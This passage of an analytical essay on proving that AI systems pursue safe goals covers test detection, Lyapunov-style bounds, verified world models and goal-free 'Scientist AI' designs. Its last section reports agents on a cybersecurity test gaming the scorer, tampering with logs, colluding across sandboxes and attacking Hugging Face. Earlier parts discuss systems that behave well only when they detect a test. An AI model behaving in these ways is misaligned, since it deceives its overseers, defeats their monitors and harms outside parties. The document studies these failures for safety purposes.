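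A system that can recognize tests poses a more basic problem. Suppose an observer assigns a 99% probability to a system behaving well everywhere and 1% to it behaving well only when it detects a test. If a system of the second kind would detect every test, a clean record is certain under both hypotheses, so the 1% stays at 1% even after a million clean tests. If it would miss one test in 1,000 and misbehave in it, 1,000 clean tests reduce the 1% to about 0.4%, and 10,000 reduce it to less than one in a million. The value of a test therefore depends on how hard it is to distinguish from ordinary use, and running more tests doesn't help if the system would detect all of them.

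MEG is also unsuited to guarantees because it is an average, and a rare disaster hardly lowers an average. An engineer could instead require good behaviour in every situation on a list, but would then have to know the system's policy in each one.

A predictive definition can still support a conditional guarantee. Suppose an engineer lists the goals a delivery robot might have and finds that three fit its past behavior: reaching the front door, reaching any door, and reaching a doormat. If all three would lead the robot safely to the porch of every house on its route, the engineer doesn't need to know which is right. This guarantee depends on the robot pursuing its goal competently and on the list being complete. Testing can rule out goals on the list, but it can't show that the list is complete.

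### Proving that a system stays within bounds

A dynamical guarantee starts from the rule by which a system's states change. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, like the regulating sets of Virgo and colleagues. If an engineer finds an invariant set that contains only safe states and starts the system there, it will stay safe as long as the rule holds.

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed a way to prove that a system approaches a target set without following every possible path. In a simple version, a Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero in the target set and positive elsewhere. This number shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. Because it never rises, the states whose number is below any given limit form an invariant set. Energy plays a similar role for the ball in the valley, since friction reduces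 it whenever the ball is moving.

Suppose a controller halves the difference between a room's temperature and its setting at each step, while draughts and sunshine change the temperature by at most 1 degree. If the error now has size *e*, the next error is at most e/2 + 1. Subtracting 2 from both gives

next error − 2 ≤ (e − 2)/2.

Any excess over 2 degrees therefore at least halves at every step. This table shows the errors if the disturbance is always as bad as possible.

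| Starting error | After one step | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 26.5 | 14.25 | 8.13 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 |

Whatever its starting value, the error ends up within 2 degrees, apart from an excess that soon becomes too small to measure. An error already within 2 degrees stays there. The target set consists of all errors of at most 2 degrees, and the Lyapunov function is the excess over 2.

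One line of algebra covers every starting temperature and every sequence of disturbances up to 1 degree, including those that have never occurred. The same algebra gives the limit on the error under other assumptions. If the disturbances can reach 3 degrees, the limit rises from 2 degrees to 6. If the controller removes a tenth of the error at each step, disturbances of 1 degree can push the error up to 10 degrees.

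Meyer and McGehee (2022) study the same question in *Intensity* for systems that change continuously. If a system returns to zero at a rate of λ times its distance from zero, and disturbances push it at a speed of at most *r*, it can only reach states within r/λ of zero. For more complicated systems, they define the intensity of an attractor as, roughly, the strength of disturbance needed to drive the system out of the attractor's basin.

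Intensity can differ between systems that look equally stable. For example, two fish stocks might both settle at 100 tonnes and return to that level equally fast after a small loss, but at its most productive size the first grows by 5 tonnes a year and the second by only 2. Steady fishing of 3 tonnes a year can wipe out the second stock but not the first, although their basins are the same size. Meyer and McGehee also prove that a model's attractor persists in a related form if the true rule of change differs from the model by less than the attractor's intensity.

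None of these proofs uses the concept of a goal. The bound on the room's temperature holds for any controller that halves the error, whether it is a simple circuit or an AI agent with a different goal. A guarantee that the system stays safe requires only an invariant set, not an attractor. A dynamical definition of a goal adds a tendency to return, which is useful if disturbances can push the system out of the safe set.

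If the target set is exactly what the developers intended, a proof that the system always reaches it comes close to guaranteeing that the system pursues the intended goal. But if the system is easy to retarget, the proof covers only one setting of the target.

### What a proof costs

The proof applies to the room only if the model is right. If someone rewires the controller, as in Levine's thermostat example, the algebra still correctly describes the original controller but not the one now in the room.

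Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such failures by assuming that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A specification that provably holds in the model for *n* steps then holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. If ε is estimated by comparing the model's predictions with past events, the estimate is subject to the same problems as forecasting from a record.

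But a model gives an engineer more ways to deal with these problems. The engineer can test the sensor, the heater and the walls separately, and can assume larger disturbances than anyone has seen. Where people are involved, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things they might do and proving that the system is safe in every case, so that no one has to predict which of them people will do.

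They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier has to cover everything the system might do, while a planner needs to predict only the consequences of the plans it is considering and can choose plans that are easy to predict.

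Writing the specification can also be difficult. It is easy to state formally that an error must stay within 2 degrees. It is also easy to state that a machine for making DNA must never produce certain pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as an early application. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is much harder, since whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. This shortens the specification, but verifying it requires a reliable way to identify the chatbot's beliefs, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

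There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can find out about basins. *Robust Non-Computability of Dynamical Systems and Computability of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Graça and Zhong, 2024) constructs a system with a stable resting point whose basin no computer can map to arbitrary precision. The system simulates a universal computer, and its resting point is the state in which the computer has halted. A starting state that encodes a program therefore leads to the resting point only if the program eventually halts, and Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. Small changes to the system's rule don't make the basin computable.

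This limit is more serious for some guarantees than for others. An engineer can confirm that a state lies in the basin by simulating the system from that state until it comes close enough to the resting point. But no method can confirm, for every state outside the basin, that it lies outside. This matters little if the resting point is the intended outcome, but if the resting point is a disaster, the engineer wants to guarantee that the system stays outside its basin.

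The construction needs an unlimited number of states, which no real machine has. Graça and Zhong also prove that the basins are computable for a large class of two-dimensional systems, those that stay within a bounded region and keep the same overall pattern of motion when the rule changes slightly. An engineer can often avoid the problem by designing a system so that a proof is easy to find, as with the controller that halves its error.

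### Can anyone prove that a system has no goal?

Some researchers would rather build AI systems without goals than prove that a system's goals are safe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities. They divide agency into affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways that concern them, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control of AI. Their design greatly restricts affordances and aims to eliminate goal-directedness.

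Under one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to report the most accurate probabilities has no such preference under this definition, but one that artificially gives twice as much weight to one class does.

Such a preference can leave traces in behaviour. Suppose a weather model's training counts rainy days twice. When the true chance of rain is 50%, the model's best forecast is 2 × 0.5 / (2 × 0.5 + 0.5), or 67%. An observer can detect the bias because it will rain on only half of the days with a 67% forecast. This test works if the bias is widespread, but if a system distorted its answers only on one rare and important subject, an observer would face the same difficulty as with the code word.

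The result of any test for goals also depends on which outcomes count. As with the one-step solver, a weather forecaster that always picks the correct percentage gets the highest possible MEG if utility can depend on both the forecast and the weather. It gets zero if utility can depend only on the weather, which the forecaster can't affect. Bengio and colleagues clearly mean something like the second case. They want a guarantee that the system isn't trying to change the world outside its answers, which is more precise than a guarantee that it has no goal. A low MEG is only a lack of evidence for a goal, so a zero for some outcomes would not rule out goals about others.

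A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, which makes it harder to separate accuracy from influence. For example, a pessimistic election forecast might discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. If the system publishes a 30% chance of victory, many stay home and the chance really is 30%. If it publishes 80%, they turn out and the chance is 80%. Both forecasts are accurate, so training the system only for accuracy doesn't determine which one it publishes, and either one will influence the election.

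Bengio and colleagues would ask the system for the probability in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or can't affect anything. This question has a single correct answer, perhaps 55%, so it gives the system no choice between outcomes. But if someone publishes the answer, it may be wrong about the real election.

Their argument relies more on this kind of design than on testing the finished system. They intend the training objective to have one best solution, which would leave the system no freedom to choose its answers. They acknowledge that a real network will only approximate that solution, but expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. A guarantee would need a limit on the remaining errors and a reason to think they don't all favour the same outcome.

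A model without goals can become part of a system that has them. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks the model what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and reports what happened. The loop of model, user and surroundings may then reach its target from many starting points and recover from setbacks, as the thermostat, heater and room do together. A proof about the model alone doesn't cover this loop. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the model as a guardrail, which would block answers that are too likely to cause harm, but add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and other social controls.

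### Outcomes, stances and internals

The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't depend on any definition of a goal. Developers can produce the AI system in any way, and it can be impossible to interpret, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. This is a strength when the specification is simple. But for a general assistant, whose outputs may affect almost anything, nearly all the work lies in building the world model and writing the specification.

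Levine considers the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. He observes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even the person operating it asks what it was trying to do. The stance may be enough to argue that a risk exists. If the goals that best predict a system's behaviour would lead to disaster in a plausible situation, developers have a reason to act even if philosophers still dispute whether the goals are real. A guarantee requires more because it must exclude every dangerous goal that fits the same behaviour.

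Facts about a system's internals might help to exclude some of them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that researchers who could reverse-engineer a neural network's algorithms might find out which variables it aims at, and that this knowledge could remain valid in new situations better than a behavioural score. But MacDermott and colleagues consider behavioural methods more practical for now, because such reverse engineering is still at an early stage. Even if researchers found a representation of a goal, they would still have to show that it controls what the network does in every relevant situation.

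A developer can use more than one kind of evidence. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the delivery robot might contain a proof that its brakes always stop it before the riverbank and a record of how often parcels reach the right door. The proof would hold for the code word even if nobody knew the code word existed. The record would support the weaker claim that the robot is useful.

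### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what people can gain by ascribing a motive to AI agents. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

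In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unauthorized message board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

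The motive of wanting to understand the scoring program connects actions that would otherwise look unrelated, much as "it is looking for food" does for an animal. It also affects how developers should respond. Storing the answers more securely might have prevented a repetition if the agents had wanted the answers. But if they wanted to understand the scoring program, they would still have a reason to attack, and developers should look for other tests in which agents might try to reach the scorer.

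But other motives may fit the same record. One of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident in a post on Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested that the system might have hidden information and influenced the evaluator simply because it was trying very hard to complete its task. Such an agent should stop cheating once it can complete the task honestly, whereas one pursuing a high score by any route might keep cheating whenever that is easier, so the two would need different remedies. The agents also did not all behave alike, since only about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack.

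According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. Knowing the motive alone would not answer any of these questions. METR acknowledges that the investigation could take weeks or months.

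Evidence for motives may also become scarcer. According to Levine, the investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to carry out the attack, and newer models can increasingly reason without producing such text.

A proof could have failed here too, if its world model had treated the sandboxes as separate. Safety engineers often combine safeguards on the assumption that they fail independently. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same attack only once in a million. Agents that tell one another how to get past a monitor break this assumption. An engineer who wanted to guarantee anything about 1,200 agents would have to model them as one system, including any unintended channels between them.
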